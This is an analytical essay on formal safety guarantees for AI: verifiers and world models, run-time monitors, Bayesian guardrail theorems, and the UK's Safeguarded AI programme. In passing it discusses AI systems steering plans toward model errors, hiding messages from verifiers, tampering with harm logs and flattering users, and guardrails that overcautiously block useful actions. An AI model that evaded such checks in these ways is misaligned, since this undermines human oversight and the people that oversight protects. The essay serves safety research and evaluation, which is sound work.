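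A proof could be useful even if it covered only ordinary software properties and not the AI's goals. Ben Goertzel (2005), in *Formal Verification of Functional Programs*, thought verification seemed necessary for safe AGI, because a bug could stop a supposedly Friendly design from being Friendly. He had narrower proofs in mind, such as a proof that two parts of a program can share memory without interfering with each other.

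A month before his reply to Loosemore, Wilson had admitted that the need for verification made most of the powerful techniques he knew, including some neural networks, difficult or impossible to use, though he believed he had found good replacements. But the most capable AI systems of 2026 are neural networks. Their developers train them on examples and feedback instead of writing their goals in code, so the chain of proofs Yudkowsky had in mind has no written goal to start from.

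## What does a guarantee about a model say about the world?

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a programme called guaranteed safe AI in 2024. Its supporters largely accept that nobody can prove much about the inside of a large neural network, so they would check the network's proposed actions before they take effect. This doesn't require an AI with a written goal. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell helped write the proposal, as did Max Tegmark, who had earlier found the gap in the collider argument.

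The check has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks whether the AI's behaviour, or a particular plan, meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam. The specification requires that water never flows over the top, and the world model assumes that the river brings in between 0 and 500 cubic metres a second. The reservoir has room for 6 million cubic metres when the AI proposes shutting the gates for three hours. At most 5.4 million could arrive in that time, so the verifier approves the plan. It would reject a four-hour plan, because 7.2 million could arrive.

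The calculation is the same however the AI came up with its plan, but it depends on the assumed inflow of 500 cubic metres a second. If a storm brings in 700, the dam will overflow within three hours even though the proof contains no mistake. This is what Dalrymple and colleagues mean by a guarantee *relative to* a world model. The guarantee can also be a probability, such as at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of an overflow each year, but that depends on the model too.

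Each part can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by level.

| Part | A low level | A middle level | A high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | A trained simulator that nobody can look inside (1) | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked (3) | A model proved consistent with the basic laws of physics (4) |
| Specification (0 to 7) | Human judges' intuitions (1) | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to state (3) | Everything people might want, in every context (7) |
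| Verifier (0 to 10) | Improvised tests (1) | Automated attacks that search for failures (4) | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure (9) |

Level 5, the highest level for world models, uses no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues think that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. But the levels measure how much safety each part would provide if its builders succeeded, not how likely the builders are to have made a mistake. A level 9 proof that uses a level 1 simulator shows only that the AI is safe in the simulator.

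### Allowing for a wrong model

The dam's model gives a range that should include whatever the river does, because nobody can predict a river exactly. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls this a *sound overapproximation*. Ammann, who also helped write the original proposal, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. That prediction can be true without being precise, and it may be all that a safety proof needs.

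The same method can cover people, whose behaviour is much harder to predict. The model can allow each person a wide range of possible actions, and the verifier must then show that the plan is safe whichever of those actions people take. A wider range is more likely to include what really happens, but it also makes the verifier reject more plans that would have been safe.

The range itself may still be wrong. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to count this. Suppose a plan runs for *n* steps, and the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε (the Greek letter epsilon) at each step. If somebody has proved the plan safe according to the model, the chance that it is safe in the real world is at least:

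(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>

With an ε of 1 in 10,000 and a plan of 1,000 steps, this gives about 90%. With an ε of one in a million and a million steps, it gives only about 37%, because ε is a hundred times smaller but the plan is a thousand times longer. If the dam's AI adjusts the gates once a minute, 1,000 steps take less than 17 hours and a million take almost two years. Guaranteeing a 99.9% chance of safety for those two years would require an ε of about one in a billion.

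These figures are minimums, and the real chance of safety may be much higher. The formula assumes that any error in the model leads to disaster, which in Ord and colleagues' terms means setting the risk if the argument fails at 100%. But a river that briefly exceeds 500 cubic metres a second will do no harm if the reservoir is nearly empty.

Running the AI for shorter periods doesn't help by itself, because a thousand plans of 1,000 steps each still add up to a million steps. A break between plans helps only if somebody uses it to check the model against what has happened.

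A *run-time monitor* is a program designed to do this by comparing the model's predictions with incoming measurements. If a gauge upstream of the dam showed 600 cubic metres a second, the monitor would hand control to a simpler backup system that opens the gates. A monitor that caught 90% of the model's errors in time would cut the effective ε from one in a million to one in ten million. Over a million steps, the guaranteed chance of safety would rise from 37% to 90%. But a monitor can catch only errors that show up in something it measures.

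### Where would ε come from?

Dalrymple and colleagues call their footnote a very simple example and don't explain how to estimate ε. One way to estimate it is from the model's record. If the model has made no errors in about 3 million steps, its users can be 95% confident that ε is below one in a million. At one step a minute, collecting that record would take nearly six years.

The record is useful only if the future resembles the past. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that powerful AI will probably create unprecedented situations and people should assume conditions will change. So an ε measured before the AI took control of the dam may be too low afterwards.

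The AI's choice of plans could also raise ε. Even if a model is wrong about only a few plans, an AI that searches through millions for the one that scores best may pick one of those few, because the model's error can make a plan look better than it is. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this problem for specifications, where a rough measure of harm may stop working once an AI tries hard to satisfy it. World models seem just as vulnerable.

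Ammann proposes a way to stop an AI from hiding messages in its answers that would also reduce this risk. The verifier would require a proof that the plan is the only one that meets the requirements. The AI could then provide that plan or refuse, but it couldn't pick a dangerous plan from many that pass. Few practical problems have exactly one solution, so she would also accept a limit on how much choice the AI has. One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would meet these conditions.

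Some errors are also present from the start. If the dam's designers forgot about melting snow, their model will be wrong every spring, even if it was accurate in autumn. If there is a 5% chance of such a flaw, the 90% in the first case falls to about 86% (0.95 × 0.905), and no improvement in ε could raise it above 95%.

Finally, the estimate of ε may be wrong. Someone might be 90% sure that ε is 1 in 10,000 but allow a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. If it is 1 in 100, the model would almost certainly fail within 1,000 steps, so the guaranteed chance of safety falls from 90% to about 81%. The footnote shows well how errors build up over time, but its result is another stated probability, and we still have to ask how likely the reasoning behind ε is to be flawed.

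### Can anyone prove things about the physical world?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that models of the physical world can provide only estimates.

Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software was free of certain internal bugs. The proof did not cover the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. If that is right, perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

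Dickson was responding partly to *Provably Safe Systems*, a 2023 paper by Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. They wanted to build important machines from parts that each had their own proof, starting with sensors and chips. Attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware, so Tegmark and Omohundro wanted the proofs to cover that too. One of their examples was a DNA synthesis machine that provably can't make dangerous organisms.

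Dickson thought this was far out of reach. He argued that to predict precisely what a new virus would do to people, scientists would have to simulate a whole human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading team simulated 20 minutes of the life of one unusually simple cell.

Omohundro replied, in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that he and Tegmark had never proposed such a simulation. Under their proposal, a biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make any others. He argued more generally that engineers can design a system to be easy to verify instead of trying to verify whatever already exists. This answers Dickson's objection about simulation well, but it leaves the hardest question, which sequences are safe, to the board's judgement rather than the proof.

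Ammann makes a more ambitious suggestion: proving that a virus can't infect people by checking whether any of its proteins could pair with a protein on the surface of human cells to let the virus in. This would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which she accepts for the sake of caution. But the check is cautious only if it covers every way a virus can enter a cell. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a check limited to proteins could pass them. It would also pass a virus that killed wheat, because it tests only for human infection.

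Omohundro also argued that physics is well enough known. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who holds that existing theories account for everything in everyday life and fail only in extreme conditions, such as near black holes. Other commenters replied that nobody can use those theories to calculate most everyday events. Omohundro answered that a proof doesn't always need a simulation. For example, conservation of energy limits how far a weight bouncing on an ideal spring can move, and we can find that limit without calculating every bounce.

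Carroll may be right, but in Ord and colleagues' terms, this would make only the theory reliable. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb understood the physics and still left the lithium-7 out of their model. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on what human cells are like, which scientists have to find out by observation.

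Bridges are probably the best example on Omohundro's side. He noted that the world has about five million of them, and that engineers build new ones with great confidence using models whose limits they know. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade after engineers understood the theory better. This shows that models of physical things can justify a lot of trust. But 0.4% is a measured failure rate, which engineers reached after many collapses, and a bridge can't search for mistakes in its designer's calculations, as an AI might.

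### Harms that nobody listed

Even with a perfect world model, the specification could be flawed. The dam's AI could prevent every overflow by opening the gates fully and flooding a village downstream. The designers could add a rule to protect the village, but they would first have to anticipate the danger.

A commenter on Dickson's post gave a harder example, in which a program exchanges ordinary messages with other computers and happens to trigger an unknown bug in somebody's database. To rule this out, a specification would have to describe every system that the program might affect. Dickson similarly argued that chatbot developers can't know where a user will repeat an answer, so they can't tell which parts of the world to model when checking whether the answer will mislead anyone.

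Ammann largely agrees about chatbots, and she doesn't think guaranteed safe AI suits problems that depend on what particular people do. She recommends it for power grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well. In those areas, designers can list the acceptable conditions and forbid everything else, which is easier than listing every harm. AI systems could also search a draft specification for surprising consequences. These methods should catch many omissions, but designers can forbid only conditions that their model can describe, so rules about water levels behind a dam won't protect a village that the model leaves out.

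The AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted and turned down co-authorship. He complained in the comments that the proposal's supporters consider only well-understood areas when they argue that it is feasible, but appeal to the dangers of AI in general when they argue that it is important. He also thought that planning for run-time monitors was excellent but would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee.

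His first complaint is fair, although securing power grids and computer networks would still limit the damage a hostile AI could do. His second is less convincing because, although the guarantee holds only while the model is right, the monitor checks whether it still is.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "guarantee". Dickson believed that supporters were promising a failure rate of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that the framework requires only a failure rate that people can quantify. Dickson had said that rough estimates of failure rates would be a much more reasonable aim, so their positions are closer than they seem. But a proved limit of 1% still depends on the model, and readers who see "guaranteed safe" may not notice that.

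### Every strategy rests on assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that anyone who claims an AI is safe relies on beliefs about the world, and those beliefs could be wrong. A company that tests its AI before release, for instance, assumes that the AI will behave the same way afterwards. With a world model, they argue, the assumptions are at least written down, so other people can look for mistakes in them.

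This is a good reason not to reject guaranteed safe AI just because its models may be wrong, but it doesn't show how much to trust any particular model. Writing down assumptions helps most when somebody can recognize them as doubtful, and Lord Kelvin could have listed all of his without mentioning radioactivity.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that good enough world models must be possible if AI is dangerous. An AI that could carry out a complicated plan to seize power would need to predict the world reliably, so people should be able to build models that do so too. But a safety proof is harder, because it has to cover every plan that the verifier might approve, while an AI could seize power by understanding one weakness very well.

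### The British programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding an attempt to put these ideas into practice. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) proposed combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs. ARIA made him director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI's decisions in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade governments to allow powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

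The plan changed because AI improved faster than Dalrymple expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that he had stopped choosing a team to develop specialized AI for the gatekeeper, for which ARIA had set aside £18 million, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founders had wrongly thought that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper is less useful if people can easily use a similar AI without one.

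Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple has become an adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann added that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. The programme now focuses on tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs, and on using those tools for cybersecurity.

ARIA reorganized its research areas in August 2026 and moved Safeguarded AI into one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. The agency says that the original area's remit continues in full and that the move affected no active funding. Since the move, ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* has listed rolling funding for Safeguarded AI as open. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

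According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, teams can apply for £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build security software with machine-checked proofs. ARIA requires them to state their assumptions about what attackers can do, and a separate team will then try to break each system. These attacks can provide evidence about whether the assumptions hold, which the proofs can't. An earlier American programme had encouraging results, as Ammann notes. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board.

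ARIA attributes the move towards software to the speed of AI progress, not the difficulty of modelling the physical world, so the move doesn't prove Dickson right. But it does postpone the best test of his argument. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. In September 2026, several of the theory projects listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* were still working on the mathematical languages in which people would write the world models. As AI takes over finding proofs, Ammann expects human checking to matter most for the specifications and assumptions, and she wants tools that search these for hidden mistakes.

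## What does a computed limit on harm leave out?

The dam's verifier relied on one world model, so a single false assumption could invalidate its guarantee. A more cautious verifier could consult many models and approve a plan only if no plausible model gave it a high risk. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues worked out when such a verifier can be trusted not to underestimate the risk. They call each model a *theory*, meaning a complete account of how the world behaves, not just the background science.

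### A committee of theories

The paper imagines a committee of wise people who each have their own theory of the world. All the theories fit the evidence equally well, and one member is right, but nobody knows which. If the members average their estimates of an action's risk, the other estimates may pull the average below the correct one. If they adopt the highest estimate, they can't underestimate the risk, because one of the estimates is correct.

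Real theories are not all equally believable. A theory's *prior* is the probability people give it before seeing the evidence, and its *posterior* is the probability afterwards. Bayes's rule calculates the posterior from the prior by giving more weight to theories that made the observations more probable.

Suppose an AI is deciding whether to give a patient a new drug, and three theories remain.

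| Theory | Posterior | Chance that the drug does serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01% |
| B | 9% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 30% |

The weighted average of the three risks is about 0.4%, but the highest is 30%. Someone has to decide whether theory C is believable enough to count.

Bengio and colleagues use a cut-off, α (alpha). They rank the theories from most to least probable, and keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. With an α of 5%, the verifier keeps A and B but drops C, so its limit on the risk is 1%. With an α of 0.5%, it keeps C as well and the limit becomes 30%. If C is true, the 1% limit is thirty times too low.

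### What the theorem guarantees

The paper's main result, Proposition 4.5, shows how low α has to be. Let δ (delta) be the chance of a wrong limit that people are willing to accept, and let P(i\*) be the prior of the true theory. If α is less than δP(i\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step *t*:

P(H<sub>t</sub> = 1 | Z<sub>1:t</sub>, τ\*, x<sub>t</sub>) ≤ the highest value of P(H<sub>t</sub> = 1 | Z<sub>1:t</sub>, τ<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>) for any theory τ<sub>i</sub> that passes the cut-off

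H<sub>t</sub> = 1 means that harm occurs at step *t*, Z<sub>1:t</sub> is everything observed so far, and x<sub>t</sub> is the situation and the proposed action. The left side is the real probability of harm, under the true theory τ\*. The inequality means that the real risk is no higher than the highest risk under any sufficiently plausible theory.

If the true theory has a prior of 10% and people accept a 1% chance that the limit is wrong, α must be below 0.1%. The verifier would then have to count theory C.

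The proof depends on how far chance evidence can lower the probability assigned to the true theory. A fair coin sometimes lands heads ten times in a row, which makes it look biased, but long misleading runs are rare. Bengio and colleagues show that 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability never rises on average as evidence comes in. They compare it to a share price that offers no expected profit. Such a share has at most a 1% chance of ever rising a hundredfold, because otherwise people could expect to make money by buying it and selling at that point.

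There is therefore at least a 99% chance that the true theory's posterior never falls below a hundredth of its prior. When this holds and α is below a hundredth of the prior, the true theory stays above the cut-off, so the highest estimate is at least as high as the correct one.

### From one in a million to 6%

Suppose a guardrail uses this method, with a δ of 1%, to block every action whose limit is above one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the limit is wrong, and the theorem doesn't restrict how likely harm is in that case. As with the nuclear safety software, the worst case is that harm is then certain, so the evidence supports only a claim that each allowed action has at most about a 1% chance of doing harm, rather than one in a million.

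The theorem also has assumptions, and δ doesn't include the chance that one of them is false. If that chance is 5%, the worst case rises to about 6%. The table adds these layers one at a time, for a single action and for longer runs.

| What the total includes | 1 action | 10,000 actions | 1 million actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-in-a-million risk per action | 0.0001% | 1% | 63% |
| Also a 1% chance that the limit is wrong | 1% | 2% | 64% |
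| Also a 5% chance that an assumption is false | 6% | 7% | 65% |

The 1% counts only once, however long the run, because Proposition 4.5 covers all the steps together. The risk from each action does add up, so a guardrail for an AI that takes millions of actions would need either a much lower limit per action or a separate limit on the total. The real risk could be far below any of these figures, but the theorem alone can't prove it.

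### What the theorem assumes

The verifier must consider the true theory and give it a prior above zero. Nobody knows which theory is true, so nobody can look up P(i\*) to check that α is low enough. A complete theory of the world would also be too large to work with. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest using partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong before a risky decision. If somebody could prove a limit for partial explanations, the verifier might not need a single model that gets everything right.

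Computing the limit also requires calculating the posteriors, and three of the paper's six open problems concern this. Exact calculation is usually impossible for realistic sets of theories, so the paper proposes training a neural network to estimate the posteriors. The verifier would then have to find the most alarming plausible theory quickly enough to check each action. The network will also make mistakes, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to correct for the dangerous ones, including loopholes that the AI proposing the actions might learn to find.

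The data must record harm correctly too. A hospital's computer might, for example, log every bad reaction to the drug. One theory predicts when patients are harmed, and another predicts when the computer *logs* a harm. As long as the log is accurate, the two theories make identical predictions, so no amount of data can show which is right. If the log then starts to miss cases, the new data will favour the theory about the log, even though the theory about patients is the one needed to predict the missed harms.

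Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer. If α is low enough, both theories will probably stay above the cut-off until the log first fails. If the theory about patients also counts tampering with the log as a harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering. This wouldn't help if the log failed on its own, because there would be no action to block. The paper also leaves open how to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into something a computer can estimate, and where the data about harm would come from.

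### The price of a smaller δ

Choosing a smaller δ strengthens the guarantee, but α then has to shrink in proportion. If the true theory has a prior of 1 in 1,000, a δ of 1% requires an α below 1 in 100,000, and a δ of 1 in a million requires an α below 1 in a billion. If the theories were all about equally plausible, the number the verifier had to consider could rise from 100,000 to a billion, and any one of them could block an action.

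A low prior has the same effect. A common way to choose priors is to halve a theory's probability for every extra bit needed to write it down. A theory that takes 100 bits, about as much as a dozen letters of text, would start with a prior of roughly 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. For 99% confidence, α would have to be below about 1 in 10<sup>32</sup>. A realistic theory of medicine would need far more than 100 bits.

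Evidence can eliminate false theories quickly. If each observation is ten times less probable under a false theory than under the true one, 32 observations cut the false theory's odds by a factor of 10<sup>32</sup>. But this works only when the theories make different predictions about what people have already seen. Existing data can't rule out a theory that matches every past observation but implies that the next new action will be a disaster, and a verifier with a very low α may have to account for it.

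Overcaution is therefore another of the paper's open problems. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate safe actions, which would give the AI evidence against needlessly alarming theories.

Refusing to act can also be dangerous. A guardrail that blocks a chatbot's answer usually does little harm, but one that stops an AI from adjusting a patient's ventilator could kill the patient. The limit covers only harm from the proposed action, so someone has to check separately that doing nothing is safe.

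### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has known features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features increase its payout. Payouts also vary randomly. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The most profitable levers are therefore the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety.

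The AI starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and learns from each payout. A game ends after 25 pulls, or earlier if the guardrail blocks every lever. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each guardrail and tried several cut-offs for the risk allowed per pull.

| How the guardrail estimated the risk | What happened |
|---|---|
| It knew the hidden list | Almost no explosions with a strict cut-off, but many when it allowed a 10% risk per pull |
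| It averaged the theories, weighted by their posteriors | No explosions with a strict cut-off, but frequent ones with a looser cut-off, and generally lower rewards than the guardrail that knew the list |
| Proposition 4.5 with α near 1 | It rarely blocked a lever, so explosions were frequent; the extra risk raised rewards only up to a point |
| Proposition 4.5 with a middling α | Similar to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
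| Proposition 4.5 with α near 0 | It blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward |

The first row shows how risk builds up even when the guardrail makes no mistakes. If every pull had a 10% chance of an explosion, the machine would explode in about 93% of full-length games. With the 10% cut-off and a high α, explosions came so early that the AI also lost rewards it could have earned later.

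The paper also reports how often the limit was too low in a test where the AI pulled levers at random and an explosion did not end the game. With a large α, the guardrail overestimated the risk of most pulls, but it usually underestimated the risk of pulls with a real 50% chance of an explosion. The overestimates came mainly from the less dangerous levers, so anyone who checks a guardrail by counting how often it overestimates risk could miss this problem.

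These underestimates don't contradict the theorem. Each hidden list has a prior of 1 in 1,024, so a 99% guarantee requires an α below about 1 in 100,000, and an α above 1 in 1,024 gives no guarantee. However, an α low enough for the 99% guarantee is at the end of the range where the guardrail blocked almost everything, so a strong guarantee apparently ruled out a useful AI in this game.

The experiment is a fair test of that trade-off, but it gives little evidence about whether the assumptions hold outside the game. In the game, the true list was always one of the 1,024 possibilities, a computer could easily consider all of them, and explosions were impossible to miss.

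### If the true theory is missing

The paper's appendix shows what can happen when no theory is correct. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories are that it lands heads 70% of the time or 30% of the time. Getting 55 heads in 100 tosses would be unremarkable, but it would make the 70% theory about 4,800 times as probable as the other. If tails means harm and α is 1 in 1,000, the guardrail would drop the theory that heads comes up 30% of the time and put the chance of harm at 30%, although it is really 50%. More tosses don't fix this. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior will keep swinging between the two theories forever, and that the swings eventually become large enough to cause the same error, however small α is.

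Later work has tried to make the set of theories so broad that the truth can't be missing. Much of it comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio helps to lead. LawZero is developing *Scientist AI*, a system proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that would make predictions without having goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues still assume that at least one of the theories is correct. They defend this assumption by allowing theories to be written in any mixture of ordinary language, mathematics and computer code, which should cover every known scientific model. The truth is then much less likely to be missing, but it may still have a low prior or be hard for a computer to find.

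The 2026 paper also changes what the guarantee is about. The 2024 theorem compares the limit with the *real* probability of harm. The newer guarantee concerns whether the AI's answers could cause harm according to the exact posterior, the best estimate anyone could make from the available data. If the data don't reveal a danger, the AI can pass this test and still be wrong. An honest predictor trained on everything Lord Kelvin knew might have confidently given the wrong age for the Earth. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't establish whether the posterior reflects the relevant dangers.

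*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) instead has the AI hand control to a trusted mentor when it is too uncertain. The AI starts from a *universal* prior, which gives some probability to every theory that a computer could run. The paper proves that the AI, when acting for itself, won't cause any given event with a simple enough description until a mentor has done so. Nobody has to list the possible harms in advance. But nobody can calculate a universal prior exactly, and the paper leaves practical approximations to future work. The guarantee also depends on the mentor, who could cause a disaster first.

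Missing theories can affect how an AI behaves as well as how it estimates risk. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses an AI that learns from rewards but has mistaken beliefs about how those rewards work. It finds that rewarding honesty more than flattery is not always enough to keep such an AI honest.

### If the estimates are imprecise

A guardrail can allow for imprecise estimates by leaving a margin, as the 2026 LawZero paper proposes. Suppose the guardrail's estimates are always within 0.2 percentage points of the exact posterior. To enforce a 1% limit, it should block any action whose estimated risk is above 0.8%. But to enforce a limit of one in a million, it would have to block every action, because it can't distinguish that risk from 1 in 500. The paper says more computing power should reduce the error, but leaves measuring it to future work.

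Other guarantees include the error in the formula. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers an AI that learns how to score possible outcomes. Let ε<sub>model</sub> be the largest error in those scores, ε<sub>ctrl</sub> be how far the AI's choices fall short of the best available, and Δ be how much a certain kind of bad behaviour lowers the true score. The probability of that behaviour is then at most:

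(ε<sub>ctrl</sub> + 4ε<sub>model</sub>) / Δ

If Δ is 1 and the AI always makes the best choice, a limit of one in a million requires scores accurate to within one in four million. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a limit on the extra harm from a learned way of acting, and that limit also weakens as the harm estimates get worse or the task gets longer. These formulas are more informative than a guarantee that assumes perfect estimates, but someone still has to show how large the errors are.

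Current AI systems are better at this kind of reasoning than people might have expected in 2024. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked language models to identify invented proteins from the results of invented experiments, so that the models couldn't rely on memory. Models that answered without reasoning first generally broke Bayes's rule. Those that could reason calculated the correct posteriors in the simpler problems, and with code they came close even in problems that have no exact formula. This is progress on one of the open problems, but the researchers supplied the list of possible proteins and the priors, whereas a guardrail in real use would have to generate its own hypotheses and priors.

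In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven leading models give consistent probabilities. He asked each model for the probability of an event, and then separately for the numbers needed to calculate it by the same rule that Ord and colleagues used. The stated and calculated probabilities should agree. They differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, the two most consistent models. Three other models gave inconsistent answers to some questions even after Potash allowed for random variation between different wordings.

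Larger disagreements tended to go with larger errors, so a guardrail could treat a large disagreement as a warning without knowing the right answer. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both answers can be wrong in the same way. Potash also chose questions whose true answers were between 10% and 90%, so his results don't show how well the models would estimate a one-in-a-million risk, which is 15,000 times smaller than a gap of 1.5 percentage points.

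Designing a neural network to be Bayesian doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Position* (2026), which argues for using Bayes's rule in the software that coordinates AI systems, warns that even these networks can break the rule when they have to approximate.

### The chance of training a dangerous predictor

An estimator could also be wrong in a more worrying way, by underestimating harm in whatever pattern would let a harmful plan succeed. The main theorem in the 2026 LawZero paper limits the chance that training produces such a predictor:

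chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>

All the untrained predictors that random starting settings could produce can be grouped by how far their answers are, overall, from the exact posterior. R<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C<sub>bad</sub> is the most that training could multiply the dangerous share of a group. If R<sub>shell</sub> were one in a billion and C<sub>bad</sub> were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

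Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small because causing serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes, which are unlikely to arise by chance, and the training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. But they admit that nobody can calculate either number in practice, so the theorem doesn't yet provide an actual limit.

The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users gradually, the guardrail might have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of them. If each mistake had a 1% chance and all 10,000 were independent, the probability would be 10<sup>-20,000</sup>. The paper presents this only as an illustration and says the theorem doesn't assume independence. That caution is necessary because a single false belief, such as that a certain kind of encouragement is harmless, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. Even a one-in-a-million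 chance of such a belief would make the figure of 10<sup>-20,000</sup> irrelevant.

Researchers could test the claim that R<sub>shell</sub> is small by searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar overall accuracy. The search would refute the claim if it found many, but it couldn't prove the claim because it might miss them.

The theorem also needs an assumption about long runs, because the guardrail checks one answer at a time and many acceptable risks could add up to an unacceptable total. Bengio and colleagues assume that the total would stay within a set limit if the predictor matched the exact posterior, and they say that anyone who uses the system must check this assumption for the harm in question.

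LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case covers only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals, and excludes deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes and larger systems that use the predictor to act. But LawZero also expects Scientist AI to provide guardrails for other AI systems, where one honest mistake could let a harmful action through.

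## How likely is harm if the safety argument fails?

Ord and colleagues couldn't estimate how likely the Large Hadron Collider was to cause a disaster if its safety report was flawed, so they worked out how low that risk would have to be. With their illustrative figures, the answer was below 0.15%, or about 1 in 650. The general rule is:

P(X|¬A) ≤ L / (N × P(¬A))

N is the number of lives at stake (6.5 billion for the collider), and L is the largest acceptable number of expected deaths (1,000 in the example). The table shows the highest acceptable risk if the argument fails, for other values of L and P(¬A).

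| Probability of a flaw | If the limit is 10 expected deaths | If it is 1,000 | If it is 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 650 | 1 in 6.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 650,000 | 1 in 6,500 | 1 in 65 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 6.5 million | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 650 |

Ord and colleagues chose a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw to be generous to the report. They thought it would be very bold to assume a flaw rate much below 1 in 1,000. A rate of 3%, which fits the record of scientific work better, would lower the 1-in-650 limit to about 1 in 200,000. They also suspected that the loss of all future generations might be worse than the 6.5 billion deaths. Counting that loss would lower the limit much further.

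A figure below 1 in 650 would need its own argument. The safety report doesn't contain one, because the probability it gives applies only if its reasoning is right. Someone who learns only that the reasoning is wrong somewhere doesn't know whether the mistake is an arithmetic slip or a missing piece of physics. They have to rely on whatever else they know about the danger, which may be very little for a new kind of experiment.

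Physicists came close to providing such an argument for black holes. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, the CERN physicist who later objected to Ord's talk, published an analysis in three stages. First, they showed that several different theories predict that tiny black holes would decay at once. Second, they considered what would follow if tiny black holes were stable. Cosmic rays would then have been making them for billions of years, and any with an electric charge would have stopped inside the Earth, yet the Earth has survived. The collider's black holes could therefore be dangerous only if they quickly lost their charge, which current physics suggests they couldn't do. Third, they supposed that the black holes could lose their charge after all. Stable black holes without a charge would either take longer to consume the Earth than it will otherwise last, or would already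 have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

The second stage estimates the danger if the first is wrong, and the third does the same for the second. Ord and colleagues praised this method. All three stages could still be wrong, but that is a much smaller worry than a mistake in a single argument.

### Would this forbid everything?

Ord and colleagues answered the pencil objection by noting that neither dropping the pencil nor holding on to it could plausibly destroy the world, so the two tiny risks cancel out.

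This reply assumes that people can tell whether a mechanism is plausible, but they sometimes miss one, as Lord Kelvin missed radioactivity. With pencils, there is also a long record of people dropping them and holding on to them without harm. With a new technology, only the option of not using it has that kind of record. Leaving a machine switched off usually keeps the world roughly as it was, while switching it on may create conditions that have never existed before. An unknown danger is then more likely to come from acting, so the two risks no longer cancel out.

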